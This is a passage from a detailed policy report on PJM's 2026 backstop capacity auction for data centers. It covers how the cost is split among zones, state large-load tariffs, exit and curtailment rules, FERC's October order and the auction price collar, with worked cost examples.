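| Leaving PJM | Transmission owners pay in advance or take over payments | Load-serving entities remain responsible until the commitments end |
| Municipal utilities and cooperatives | Some can opt out | No opt-out |

The new starting point matters for data centers that open late. Suppose PJM had expected a zone's large loads to use 2,000 MW in summer 2026 and 3,500 MW in 2028. Under the July formula, the zone's growth would be 1,500 MW. If several projects fell behind and the large loads used only 1,600 MW in 2026, growth under the October formula would be 1,900 MW, because the late projects would correctly count as new demand.

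The change can also reduce a zone's share. Data centers in Dominion's zone used 12% more power in summer 2025 than PJM had forecast, and if they exceed the forecast by a similar amount in 2026, the zone would have less growth to charge for. If PJM compared whole-zone peaks, a cool summer in 2026 would make growth look larger than it was, so PJM would need to adjust for the weather or measure the large loads separately.

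Counting only firm growth should keep many speculative projects out of the formula, and states and distributors should learn more from the reports about which customers are causing the charge. A zone still benefits from reporting low growth, so PJM and its consultant will need to check the reports closely.

PJM Inside Lines describes the lower deposit as a balance between protecting members against default and giving companies flexibility, but does not give the new rate. A deposit equal to three years of charges in the earlier example would be about $250,000 per megawatt, or $1.7 billion for the full target. Suppliers could afford that much more easily, but if one of them failed early in the term, the others would have more to pay.

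The new exit rule puts the duty to pay on the companies that buy capacity, which makes more sense than putting it on the owners of power lines. But the rule works only if those companies can pay. A large utility can keep paying after it leaves PJM, but a retail supplier that has lost its customers may have no money left, and the smaller deposit would then matter a lot.

PJM removed an opt-out for areas whose rates states do not regulate, mainly those served by municipal utilities and cooperatives. To use it, a distributor would have had to show that it could not pass the cost to its large customers, and get written support from the governor, its rate regulator and those customers. PJM would then have bought less capacity. Data centers in those areas would still have drawn on the region's limited supply, so other customers have reason to welcome the removal. A cooperative that has already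 signed a fixed-price contract with a data center may now have to collect the charge from its other members.

The consulting firm ICF concluded that the revised plan reduces the risks to utilities, Howland reported in November. That seems right, given the smaller deposits and the new exit rule, but it does not necessarily mean that households face less risk.

### If the data center never opens

PJM says it wants to charge large loads for the capacity they make necessary. The amendment makes it more likely that the right zones will pay, but load-serving entities still owe PJM the money. A data center would owe it directly only if it became a load-serving entity. PJM has not announced any change to the fallback, so households could still end up paying if a distributor fails to assign the cost.

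If a developer cancels a project before the distributor reports its firm growth, PJM can leave the project out of both the zone's share and the amount PJM buys. This is the best outcome for everyone else, and the new reporting rule makes it more likely.

A later cancellation is harder to deal with. If one of the five data centers in the 25% zone drops out after PJM has signed up the new plants, the zone still owes $143 million a year. The distributor could divide the missing $28.7 million among the other four, raising each one's cost from $28.7 million to about $35.8 million, but they would probably object to paying for a competitor's abandoned project. If the distributor spread the missing amount across the zone instead, the 3 kW household would pay about $9 a year.

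The Energy Department promised in January that data centers would pay whether or not they used the power, but PJM's formula cannot guarantee that either. If a data center closed after five years, its share of the cost for the remaining ten years would be $287 million, at $28.7 million a year. The developer would owe that money only if its contract or the state's rules for large customers required it to pay after leaving.

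## How states decide whether data centers or households pay

PJM bills utilities and retail suppliers for the backstop, and state utility commissions set the rules for which customers pay. In January, the governors of all 13 PJM states promised rules that would charge data centers, and much of the plan's protection for households depends on that promise.

### Where PJM's authority ends

When a commission sets a regulated utility's rates, it first decides how much the utility may collect in total. It then divides that amount among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and factories. Commissions generally try to charge each class for the costs it causes, but people disagree about what causes a cost.

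Suppose a utility owes $143 million a year for the backstop, and households make up 40% of its peak demand. If the commission divides the charge in proportion to peak demand, households pay about $57 million. If it divides the charge in proportion to demand growth since 2026, and data centers account for all of that growth, households pay nothing.

FERC lets the states decide whether data centers or households pay. In its case on data centers built beside power plants, it found that states have "exclusive jurisdiction" over how certain transmission costs reach individual retail customers, according to Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*. PJM's board took the same view of the backstop in July, writing that "state action will be essential", the American Public Power Association reported.

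The board also gave states a direct say in how suppliers share the backstop obligation. In its July 31 letter, PJM said its bills will follow the division a retail regulator sets, if the local distributor reports it. Otherwise PJM will apply its own default, under which households could pay.

### PJM's letter to the governors

Mills (2026) warned the governors in a May 5 letter that backstop costs could reach other consumers, and asked them to act on their promise "as soon as possible". He sent copies to all five FERC commissioners, the White House, the Energy Department and the president of the organization that represents the region's state regulators.

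The letter set no deadline and proposed no rule for states to copy. It documented PJM's warning to the states, which could help PJM if household bills rise.

Two weeks later, PJM's board moved the auction forward to September, leaving states about four months, which was probably too little time. In Ohio, the commission took more than eight months to approve a settlement that the main parties to a case about data center rates had filed in October 2024. Governors also cannot order a result, because commissions have to base their decisions on evidence, and in Virginia the legislature, not the governor, chooses the commissioners.

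State regulators had asked PJM to do more of the cost allocation itself. In March, their organization, OPSI (2026), urged PJM to assign the costs and risks of new capacity to new large loads "as directly as possible". It also wanted PJM to identify which of those customers had obtained new capacity.

### What a large-load rate does

State utility commissions usually start by creating a separate rate class for very large customers. This lets them track the cost of serving those customers and set terms that would make no sense for a household. The commission still has to decide which costs to assign to the class, so creating it does not by itself protect anyone.

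A minimum payment deals with the data center that uses less power than it ordered. Suppose a data center reserves 300 MW and the utility charges $6 a month for each kilowatt of demand, a made-up price for the use of its wires. If the data center needs only 150 MW, its bill depends on the minimum:

| Minimum payment | Demand billed | Yearly wires bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 MW | $10.8 million |
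| 65% of the reserved amount | 195 MW | $14.0 million |
| 85% of the reserved amount | 255 MW | $18.4 million |

A long contract keeps that minimum in place for years, and a customer that leaves early owes an exit fee. If the fee equals three years of minimum payments, the data center in the 85% row would owe about $55 million. If it left with seven years remaining, it would avoid paying more than half of the $129 million it had agreed to pay over those years. Collateral ensures there is some money to collect if the developer goes bankrupt.

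A commission could apply the same tools to the backstop. For a 500 MW data center that owed $28.7 million a year, an exit fee equal to three years of payments would raise $86 million. If the data center left with ten years of payments remaining, other customers would still have to cover about $200 million unless another data center took over the obligation. A larger exit fee would protect them better, but fewer developers would accept it.

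Under direct assignment, the commission tells the distributor to assign the backstop megawatts to new data centers. Unlike the other tools, this decides who owes the charge. Without it, a data center could meet every term of a strict contract for its wires while households paid for the new power plants.

### Ohio's rule

On July 9, 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered AEP Ohio, which delivers power in central Ohio and other parts of the state, to create a rate for data centers (PUCO, 2025). The commission's chair, Jenifer French, said the order would protect other customers while letting data centers "continue to thrive".

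The rate applies to new data centers above 25 MW and to existing ones that expand by more than that. According to the law firm Vorys, a data center can take up to four years to build up its demand and must then stay for at least eight more years. It pays for up to 85% of the capacity it reserved, compared with 65% under the old rate. Data centers without strong credit ratings and plenty of cash must post more collateral. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that the collateral is half the minimum charges and the exit fee is three years of payments.

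The 85% minimum payment rule covers only grid costs. AEP said the payments would cover the infrastructure needed to bring electricity to the data centers. AEP Ohio's customers can choose who supplies their power, so a data center's supplier pays for its capacity, and their contract determines what the data center owes for it. The 85% minimum would therefore not collect any of the backstop charge.

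A data center that signed a 12-year contract in mid-2026 could leave in 2038, about five years before the backstop commitments end in May 2043 under PJM's July design.

The rate also applies only to agreements signed after it took effect, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. Exempting customers who signed under older terms is common, but it would work badly for the backstop, because PJM bases its purchase mostly on data centers that already have firm commitments to open by 2028. A state rule adopted in 2027 that covered only new agreements would miss many of the customers that PJM is buying the capacity for.

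### What happened to the requests

Before the new rate, AEP Ohio said it had about 30,000 MW of data center requests. Its first count afterwards was about 13,000 MW, and New Project Media reports that the total later shrank further. Developers had 45 days to ask for a study and had to pay a fee. AEP Ohio then studied the projects in groups and offered contracts that required large financial commitments. It will use the smaller total when it plans transmission with PJM.

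This is the clearest evidence so far that these rates change what developers do, but it does not show that household bills fell. Some of the missing projects were probably duplicates or speculative proposals that would never have opened, and others may have moved to another state or decided to generate their own power. Even so, removing doubtful projects early could keep AEP Ohio from building unused lines and PJM from buying unneeded capacity.

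### Rules in other states

Virginia's rule goes further than Ohio's because it also covers the cost of power plants. In November 2025, the State Corporation Commission approved a new rate class for Dominion customers that use at least 25 MW. They must sign up for 14 years and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and 60% of the generation capacity. The class takes effect on January 1, 2027.

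| State | Rule | Customers covered | Costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | AEP Ohio's rate, approved July 2025 | Data centers above 25 MW | Wires and grid connections |
| Virginia | Dominion's new class, approved November 2025 | Customers of 25 MW or more | Wires and part of generation, with no specific rule for the backstop |
| Maryland | A 2025 law that told utilities to propose rates by September 2026 | Customers of at least 100 MW with steady demand | Mainly wires and grid connections |
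| Pennsylvania | A model rate that the commission proposed in November 2025 | Customers above 50 MW, or 100 MW across several sites | Wires and grid connections |

Dominion owns power plants and buys capacity for most of its customers, so Virginia's commission could add the backstop charge to the new class fairly easily if it chose to. The 60% minimum would not cover the full cost if a data center used much less power than it had reserved.

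Pennsylvania's approach is the weakest of the four because utilities do not have to adopt the model. In New Jersey, the regulator's staff wanted PJM to make data centers commit to buying the capacity themselves, which would reduce the need for a state rate.

The thresholds also differ from PJM's. A 30 MW data center falls under AEP Ohio's rate but below PJM's 50 MW threshold for a large load. A 60 MW data center in Maryland would be a large load under PJM's threshold but not under the state's 2025 law. If a state used its existing customer class to assign the backstop charge, the class could leave out some of the customers responsible for the charge.

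### When customers can choose their supplier

A data center in Ohio, Pennsylvania, Maryland or New Jersey can buy its power from a supplier whose prices the state commission does not set. The commission sets the distributor's rates for using the wires, but PJM sends the backstop bill to the supplier, so the commission cannot add that charge to the data center's supply price.

The commission can still control the distributor. If it orders the distributor to assign 100 MW of the backstop obligation to a data center, PJM will bill that data center's supplier for 100 MW. The supplier will normally recover the money from the data center, because households could switch to a cheaper competitor if it charged them instead. If the data center changes suppliers, the obligation should move with it, as the regular capacity obligation does.

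This could work well for new supply contracts. Under an older fixed-price contract, the supplier may have no right to add the charge and would then have to absorb the cost or renegotiate.

Delay could cost households money even if the state eventually protects them. Companies that supply New Jersey households on the default plan commit to a price for three years. A contract that starts in June 2027 would include the first two years in which PJM could charge for the backstop. A supplier that does not know whether it will owe the charge will probably ask for a higher price to cover the risk.

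Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the backstop could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs, or about $37 million a year if spread evenly over 15 years (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). The advocate made the estimate before PJM amended its plan and before utilities lowered their forecasts, so the cost could now be much smaller.

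### The information states need

A commission cannot assign costs to data centers without knowing which data centers caused them. In June, a group of large industrial customers and consumer advocates from Pennsylvania and Illinois asked PJM in a letter for better records. McNees Wallace & Nurick's *Positioning States for Success in Retail Cost Allocation* (2026), the letter they sent, argued that states could allocate these costs successfully only if PJM's rules gave them the tools.

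They wanted distributors and suppliers to report each new large customer separately, including where it connects, how much power it has requested, how quickly its demand will grow and how firm its commitment is. PJM would also list the backstop charge separately on each supplier's bill, with an entry for each data center and any exemption it had earned by bringing its own capacity or agreeing to curtailment.

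Suppose a supplier serves three data centers and 200,000 households. If PJM sent the supplier one combined capacity bill, a commission would have to work out how much each data center added to it. With separate entries, the commission could check whether the supplier had charged the right customers. The letter acknowledged that retail customers would end up paying for the new billing systems.

PJM's new registry of large loads meets part of the request. It can identify the customers for a state, but the state still needs an order requiring them to pay.

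### Municipal utilities and cooperatives

State commissions often do not set rates for municipal utilities and cooperatives. City councils usually set them for municipal utilities, and boards elected by members usually set them for cooperatives. A governor's promise about state commissions therefore does little for customers of these utilities.

These utilities usually own the local wires and also supply the power, so they can put the backstop charge in the data center's contract without relying on a separate retailer.

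But a small utility has few other customers to share the cost if that contract fails. Suppose a town's peak demand is 50 MW and a new data center adds 100 MW. If the region as a whole adds 10,000 MW and PJM buys 6,831 MW at its price limit, the town's backstop charge would be about $5.7 million a year at the current capacity price:

| What happens | Yearly cost for a household using 3 kW at the peak |
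|---|---|
| The data center pays the whole charge | Nothing |
| The town divides the charge among all customers by peak demand | $115 |
| The data center closes and everyone else pays | $344 |

If PJM bought only 630 MW, the cost in the last row would fall to about $32. The town would still have good reason to ask for substantial collateral before letting the data center connect. PJM Inside Lines reported that PJM dropped the municipal opt-out in October, so the town can no longer rely on it.

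### Objections from manufacturers and technology companies

Ohio manufacturers have challenged AEP Ohio's data center rate in the state's Supreme Court, although the rate does not apply to their factories. They argue that a utility should not be able to single out one industry. "Which type of business is next on the utility's chopping block?" their association asked in its appeal, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

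Utilities can generally charge customers different rates if there is a good reason. A data center can add as much demand as a small city in a few years, and the utility may have to build equipment that nobody else needs if the project fails. A large factory can create the same risk, but AEP Ohio's rate would not apply to it. Virginia avoids this problem by defining its rate class by size and pattern of use, but manufacturers might like that even less, because some of them could fall into that class.

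The manufacturers also said AEP Ohio had given regulators no concrete evidence for the 30,000 MW of demand it expected. The later drop in requests suggests the manufacturers were right to doubt that number. The drop also supports the rate, because requiring developers to commit money showed how serious they were.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all later signed the White House pledge to pay for their own power, also opposed the Ohio settlement. They backed a different proposal that would have shifted more costs to households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The Consumers' Counsel represents residential customers and had signed the settlement that regulators approved. The companies' opposition shows how far they can differ from regulators over what counts as paying for their own power.

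The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, argues in *Undermining Ohio’s Competitive Edge* (2026) that the rate will drive data centers off the grid. It says connecting to AEP's grid can take four to five years, while an on-site gas turbine can start running in 12 to 18 months. Developers in a hurry may pay more for their own power, and a data center that leaves the grid pays nothing toward the cost of the wires.

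That risk is real, but the comparison overstates the effect of the rate. The institute attributes the four to five years to PJM's connection queue, which is for power plants, not data centers. Any delay in connecting a data center would also exist without the 85% minimum. A developer who has not already reserved a large gas turbine may wait three to four years for one. If a data center generates all its own power, PJM needs to buy less capacity, which partly offsets the loss of that customer.

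A data center could also move to a state with easier terms. If it stayed in PJM, its demand would still affect the regional capacity price, so the state it left would still bear some of the cost. But that state would owe less for the backstop, because PJM divides the charge according to where large loads grow. Similar rules across the region would give developers less reason to choose a state for its terms, but the governors did not agree on a common threshold, contract length or minimum payment.

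### Progress by December 2026

As of December 5, AEP Ohio's rate was in force, and Dominion's new class was less than a month from taking effect. Maryland's commission has to approve the rates that utilities propose under the 2025 law, and Pennsylvania's utilities can decide whether to follow the model. All four efforts began before the governors signed the January Statement. They provide useful protection against the cost of wires and, in Virginia, of some generation, but they are weak evidence that the governors have kept their promise about the backstop.

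The auction's delay has given states more time. PJM would not charge anyone for the backstop before June 2028, so a state without a rule when bidding opens in March could still adopt one in time to protect households from the first bill. A commission that took as long as Ohio's did to approve a settlement would need to receive one by about September 2027 to meet that date. But data centers will keep signing contracts in the meantime, and they may argue that later rules should not apply to them.

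## Private contracts, own generation and curtailment as alternatives

Under the January Statement of Principles, data centers could avoid the backstop cost by securing new capacity of their own or agreeing to curtailment. The first option is still open, though a company may not save much by using it. On October 9, FERC rejected PJM's plan for the curtailment option.

### Private contracts

In 2026, PJM tried to get data center companies to sign contracts with developers of new plants. It issued a request for proposals on June 9 and expected the first matches in August. The companies negotiate their own terms through PJM's consultant, Charles River Associates. A company can therefore look for a plant that suits its data center's location and timetable, which it could not do through the auction.

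A contract for a new plant reduces the amount PJM has to buy, but the company that signed it may still have to pay for PJM's purchases. Under PJM's fallback, a data center that has already paid for a plant would be billed along with everyone else in its zone.

A private contract also looks expensive next to a small auction. At the ratio PJM used in July, a 300 MW data center needs 282 accredited MW. Suppose it could sign a contract at $500 per megawatt-day while the regular price stays at $325:

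| Choice | Yearly cost above the regular capacity price |
|---|---|
| Private contract for all 282 MW | $18.0 million |
| Share of a 6,831 MW backstop at $555 | $17.2 million |
| Share of a 630 MW backstop at $555 | $1.6 million |

The last two rows assume that large loads across the region grow by 10,000 MW and that distributors charge only new data centers. If PJM buys the full amount, the two choices cost about the same. If it buys 630 MW, a company that cares only about this charge would do better to wait for the auction.

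Companies may also sign because they want the plant's electricity as well as its capacity, or because they joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and promised to "build, bring, or buy" new supply. The threat of curtailment was supposed to be another reason. PJM (2026) told FERC in August that data center representatives wanted clear curtailment rules before they finalized contracts for new plants, but FERC rejected those rules two months later.

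As of December 5, 2026, PJM does not appear to have published how many deals its matching process produced. The smaller auction target is not evidence that it produced many, since the Jefferies analysts linked the smaller target to lower demand forecasts.

### Which deals add capacity

A data center can sign a very large power contract without adding to the region's supply. PJM tried to address this with its "bring your own new capacity" rules, set out in its *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026). The rules were part of the curtailment plan, and a data center that met them would have avoided the earlier power cuts.

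| Source of the power | Would it have counted? |
|---|---|
| New power plant or battery | Yes |
| Upgrade to an existing plant | Only the added capacity |
| Plant that had retired by April 10, 2026, and is rebuilt | Yes |
| Existing plant that already sells capacity in PJM | No |
| Plant that stays open past its planned closing date | No |

The distinction matters for nuclear deals such as the October 2026 agreement between Google and Constellation. Buying the output of a reactor that already runs adds no capacity to the region. Upgrading a reactor or restarting a closed one would add some. A contract that keeps an old reactor from closing prevents a loss of capacity, but PJM decided not to count delayed closures.

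The example data center would have needed about 357 MW of gas turbines to cover its 282 accredited MW. PJM would have checked the amount only in the first year, so a later cut in the plant's accreditation would not have exposed the data center to curtailment. The plant would have had to sell its capacity in PJM's auctions for ten years at whatever price resulted. It could have been anywhere in the region, although states could have added their own location rules.

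The data center would also have kept its protection if the plant broke down during an emergency, though the plant's owner would still have faced PJM's usual penalties. This protection is generous, but paying for a plant gives the data center little control over problems such as a frozen gas pipeline.

These rules were dropped along with the rest of the curtailment plan. PJM has a separate test for reducing the auction target, which also requires a new plant.

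### A faster connection for large plants

A company that pays for a new plant still has to get it connected. FERC approved PJM's expedited connection track on June 9 (FERC, 2026). The plant's developer applies, not the data center. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026), the track is for large new plants or expansions and is limited to ten requests a year, as PJM's board had planned. A developer must commit to a firm opening date and have a promise of faster state permits, usually from the siting authority but in some cases from a state executive officer.

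A concurring statement in FERC (2026) puts the total at up to 20 projects over two years, each due to open within three years. If all 20 had 250 accredited MW each, the minimum PJM's board set in January, they would supply 5,000 MW, almost three quarters of the shortfall in the July auction. But a project whose developer applied this autumn might not open until late 2029, more than a year after the start of the delivery year with that shortfall.

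Other developers have to use the regular process. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that 811 projects applied for the first round and 715 qualified, totaling 201.5 GW at full output, about half of it gas. Many of these plants will probably never open, given how many developers have abandoned projects after finishing PJM's studies.

PJM can also remove projects from the regular process over problems with their applications. Troutman Energy Report (2026) describes a 750 MW project that Oklo, a nuclear company, submitted in April. PJM found six problems with the application in May and five more possible ones in June, then removed the project in August. Oklo complained to FERC that it had fixed the first six in time, but FERC ruled against it on September 24.

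### Data centers beside power plants

A developer can also build a data center next to a power plant and take much of the plant's electricity directly. The developer usually still wants a grid connection in case the plant stops. Until recently, PJM let customers subtract an unlimited amount of on-site generation from their demand when it calculated their transmission charges. National Law Review reports that FERC has approved a limit of 50 MW because large loads could otherwise rely on the grid without paying for it.

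FERC also told PJM to offer data centers beside power plants a choice of three grid services, which FERC (2026) lists. For a 500 MW data center beside a 400 MW plant, the choice could work like this:

| Service | What the grid supplies | Yearly capacity cost at the July auction price |
|---|---|---|
| Full firm service | Up to 500 MW | $55.8 million |
| Firm contract for part of its demand | Up to 100 MW | $11.2 million |
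| Non-firm service | Power only when lines have room and there is no emergency | Nothing |

The first option includes a temporary non-firm service that lets a data center start before the grid upgrades it needs are finished. The other two require separate meters and equipment that limits how much the data center draws from the grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. If the neighboring plant failed, a data center with a 100 MW contract would have only that 100 MW and its backup generators.

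PJM does not have to buy capacity for customers on non-firm service. This service is probably closest to the bargain in the January Statement, in which a data center accepts less reliable power and avoids the cost of new plants. So far, it applies only to data centers beside power plants. In July, PJM asked FERC for more time to write the detailed rules so that it could develop similar services for other large loads at the same time.

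### How PJM planned to cut data centers first

PJM's broader curtailment plan, the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, would have been compulsory for large loads that started up after June 1, 2027, without enough new capacity. It would also have covered growth at existing sites. If a 30 MW data center grew to 60 MW, PJM would have treated the added 30 MW as a new large load.

Before each delivery year, PJM would have set a maximum cut equal to the region's capacity shortfall or the demand of uncovered large loads, whichever was smaller. If the shortfall was 6,000 MW and uncovered data centers needed 8,000 MW, PJM would have made each zone responsible for cutting up to three quarters of its uncovered demand, or 1,500 MW for a zone with 2,000 MW. If PJM then needed a 1,000 MW cut across the region, that zone would have had to provide 250 MW.

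The utility would have had ten minutes to complete the cut, after choosing the customers in advance with state officials.

PJM would have used this power before most of its other emergency measures. The steps below combine its description of normal operations with the sequence in PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026):

| Stage | What PJM would do |
|---|---|
| Supply gets tight | Run available plants and stop non-firm exports and transmission service |
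| First emergency level | Cut uncovered new data centers, then call on customers who are paid to reduce demand |
| Second level | Call on more paid reductions and run plants at their emergency limits |
| Third level | Use backup generators, lower the voltage and finally disconnect customers |

A data center with permission to run its backup generators could have switched to them and kept its computers on, because PJM only needed it to stop drawing power from the grid. But a site whose generators took longer than ten minutes to start, or covered only part of its demand, would have had to shut down some equipment.

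PJM's July design set no yearly limit on the hours of curtailment. In January, the board had expected curtailment for "a limited number of hours", and a PJM official told FERC that PJM would curtail data centers under this obligation only when reserves ran short, not routinely. There might have been no cuts in a mild year, but a company that had to sign contracts with its own customers would have had little way of knowing how much it could be curtailed in a severe one.

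Data centers that reduced their demand could have received up to half the rate PJM charges plants that fail in an emergency. Other customers in the zone would have covered the cost, because PJM reasoned that the cuts protected them. That seems to conflict with the aim of protecting households from the cost of data centers, though a data center could have waived the payment.

PJM also wanted to exclude uncovered large loads from its auction forecasts starting with 2029/2030. The exclusion would apply only to growth beyond the level in the 2028/2029 forecast. In January, PJM's board had argued against excluding data centers because doing so probably would not lower the price. By August, PJM was telling FERC that a data center's failure to bring new supply should not raise prices for other customers.

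The backstop would also have given data centers that paid for it better protection from power cuts. If a distributor assigned a data center some of the new capacity, PJM would have counted that data center as covered once the plants were running.

### What governors, companies and utilities wanted

On June 18, PJM's staff switched to a voluntary curtailment program and left other safeguards to the states. Six days later, PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026), a letter from the leaders of nine states and Washington, D.C., urged PJM to restore a mandatory program across the region. They warned of a "patchwork" of state rules and said PJM should not give up on a mandatory program just because someone might sue. The states included Republican-led Tennessee and Indiana as well as Democratic-led Pennsylvania and Virginia.

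None of the 11 curtailment proposals that PJM's members voted on in June won two-thirds support. The only part with broad support was the registry of large loads. The board restored compulsory cuts on July 27, and PJM filed the plan on August 13.

Some people thought the plan was too weak. PJM's market monitor had filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could refuse to connect large loads it could not serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint in March, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. Supporters of the complaint said PJM should not encourage data centers if they interfered with its main job. Refusing a connection would protect other customers more surely than curtailment, but it would also turn away a data center that could run on backup power for the few hours when the grid was short of power.

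Data center companies wanted certainty about the rules, which would affect how much new capacity they needed to buy. Utilities would have had the difficult job of carrying out the cuts, which could mean disconnecting a 300 MW customer in ten minutes. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July and said other customers should not bear most of the cost of serving data centers.

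### FERC's order of October 9

FERC rejected the curtailment service and the rules for bringing new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report, it did so because parts of the plan appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction and PJM had not shown that other parts were reasonable and free of undue discrimination. FERC could still accept the registry and the definition of a large load because PJM had agreed to let it rule on parts of the plan separately.

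The commissioners cited the Federal Power Act on jurisdiction, writing that it "leaves to the states alone 'any other sale' — most notably any retail sale", according to an extract from The Hill in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

PJM had tried to avoid this problem by arguing that it would only tell utilities how many megawatts to cut, while states chose the customers and divided the costs. It also cited the Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, where FERC has approved a service that lets large loads connect early if they accept interruptions. But PJM's plan singled out a class of retail customers, defined by their size, their opening date and whether they had paid for a power plant. The rule's purpose was still to make those customers lose power first, even if states made the final choice.

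PJM's opening date could also give rise to the discrimination objection. Suppose two identical 300 MW data centers open next door to each other, one in May 2027 and the other in July, and neither has its own supply. Both add to the shortage, but only the second would face the early cuts. PJM argued that new large loads were different because they caused the shortage and could avoid curtailment by bringing capacity. That is a fair reason to treat them differently from households, but a weaker one for treating the July data center differently from the one that opened in May.

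Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result but wrote a separate statement. The decision does not prevent PJM from trying again with a different design.

### What is left of curtailment

States can still decide that data centers should lose power first. In the worst emergencies, PJM tells each utility how much demand to cut, and the utility follows a plan that its state can influence. Virginia's regulators had announced workshops on the subject by August. The new registry should help because it records each large load's location and backup generation.

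The governors' worry about a patchwork of state rules now looks justified. If Virginia cut power to data centers first and Ohio did not, a regional shortage could leave Ohio households without power while Ohio data centers kept running. A state might also hesitate to act alone if it thought stricter rules would send investment elsewhere.

Data centers can still volunteer to use less power in exchange for payment, as other large customers do. Those beside a power plant can also use the new non-firm service. Neither option requires data centers without their own supply to cut their demand before other customers in an emergency. When the 2027/2028 delivery year begins in June, PJM will have less capacity than its standard requires and no regional rule giving households priority over new data centers.

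### PJM's November proposal

On November 16, PJM filed a separate plan to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM was responding to FERC's June order on large loads, one of six that the commission sent to grid operators, according to the law firm White & Case.

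Suppose a 400 MW data center and a 400 MW plant are proposed for connection near the same substation. If engineers study them separately, as they do now, each may appear to need a new line, one to bring power in and the other to carry it out. A joint study could show that the two need much less new equipment. Commissioner Rosner made a similar point in June, saying that planning them separately worsens the delays and costs of new infrastructure (*Commissioner Rosner's Remarks*, 2026).

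A joint review would be most useful to companies that bring their own supply, because they could learn the connection costs of the data center and the plant at the same time. It would not replace the curtailment rules FERC rejected, since a study can show that the lines can carry the load without ensuring there is enough generation to serve it.

If PJM filed the changes under section 205, as it had planned, FERC's usual 60-day review would end on January 15, 2027, about six weeks before bidding opens in the backstop auction.

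## The price cap for existing power plants

The January signers wanted PJM to offer new plants up to 15 years of steady income and to keep limiting what existing plants earn. The price collar holds the regular auction price between about $175 and $325 per megawatt-day, but winners of the backstop auction can receive more.

### Pennsylvania's complaint

Governor Josh Shapiro and Pennsylvania filed their complaint at FERC on December 30, 2024, five months after the first expensive auction. They argued that PJM's rules could cost customers up to $20.4 billion over two delivery years without bringing in new plants or keeping old ones open. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint* (2025), they wanted a lower maximum price until PJM finished its next review of the demand curve.

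PJM settled before FERC ruled on the complaint. It agreed to lower the maximum price from about $500 to $325 for the next two auctions and raise the minimum from zero to $175. FERC approved both limits in April 2025. Each limit moved by about $175, and PJM said the equal changes would reassure investors who were giving up income in good years. The market monitor saw no economic reason to change the limits equally or to set any minimum above zero. New Jersey's regulator would have preferred no minimum but accepted one to get the cap.

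Constellation, Calpine and Talen, which own many existing plants, supported the deal. Calpine and Talen also stressed that they wanted no more auction delays.

### How the collar changes the demand curve

PJM draws its usual demand curve, cuts off the top at the upper limit and extends a flat line to the right at the lower one. For 2028/2029, the prices would be roughly:

| Capacity bought, as a share of the requirement | Price without the collar | Price with the collar |
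|---|---|---|
| 95.6% (the July 2026 result) | $555 | $325 |
| 100% | $444 | $325 |
| 101.5% | $277 | $277 |
| 104% | $123 | $175 |
| 106% or more | Zero | $175 |

The price therefore reaches the cap while PJM still has about 1% more capacity than it needs, and a shortage cannot raise the price further. East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which supplies power to local cooperatives, told FERC that the cap would turn a price risk into a reliability risk. FERC replied that the cooperative had not shown that the region would become unreliable.

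PJM's consultant, the Brattle Group, had estimated that the collar would keep shortages well within the one-day-in-ten-years standard, but its simulations used historical conditions. The price fell to the lower limit in 45.6% of the simulations and reached the cap in only 11.4%, while all three real auctions under the collar have ended at the cap. The simulations are therefore of little use for judging reliability in the current shortage.

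The tariff sets the limits at $256.75 and $138.25 per megawatt of full rated output. PJM divides them by the credit its reference turbine receives, so that the turbine's owner would earn the same at the cap even if the credit changed. The cap for the December auction is higher because that credit has fallen from 79% to about 76%.

In the smaller follow-up auctions, PJM cannot sell back surplus capacity below the lower limit, but other companies can trade at lower prices. In February 2026, one of these auctions cleared at $164.70 per megawatt-day, about $12 below that year's lower limit, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection Latest Power Auction Results In $164.70/MW-Day Clearing Price* (2026).

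### The extension to 2030

In January 2026, FERC approved a new demand curve for the years after the original collar. Commissioner David Rosner praised it for winning the support of a supermajority of PJM's members. PJM expected the curve to set a maximum price of about $550 in the next auction, with no minimum above zero. FERC said prices should be able to rise above the cost of a new plant when supply is tight, so that they average out to that cost over the long run.

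After receiving hundreds of comments, PJM's board decided on February 12 to seek an extension of the collar. *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (PJM, 2026) cites the support of the White House and the governors.

In its *Proposal to Extend The Price Cap and Price Floor* (2026), filed on February 27, PJM wrote that higher prices "intended to stimulate new entry may not be necessary". It said the next two auctions would take place only about 23 and 29 months before delivery, too late for most new plants. It also doubted that many developers would offer new plants in the regular auctions while they waited for the backstop. PJM did not argue that the new curve was wrong.

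Constellation and another plant owner, Earthrise Energy, protested, arguing that PJM should first study how the two auctions would affect each other. PJM (2026) replied that uncertainty about those effects was a reason to keep the collar. Other companies proposed different caps, ranging from $175 to $420. The market monitor supported the cap but still opposed the minimum.

FERC approved the extension on April 28. It reasoned that a temporary collar would keep prices stable while PJM worked on broader market changes, according to Troutman Energy Report. In a concurring statement, Rosner sympathized with the protesters and said he did not vote lightly. He warned that extending the collar without other reforms would "only make the situation in PJM more challenging", and pointed to the backstop auction as one of those reforms.

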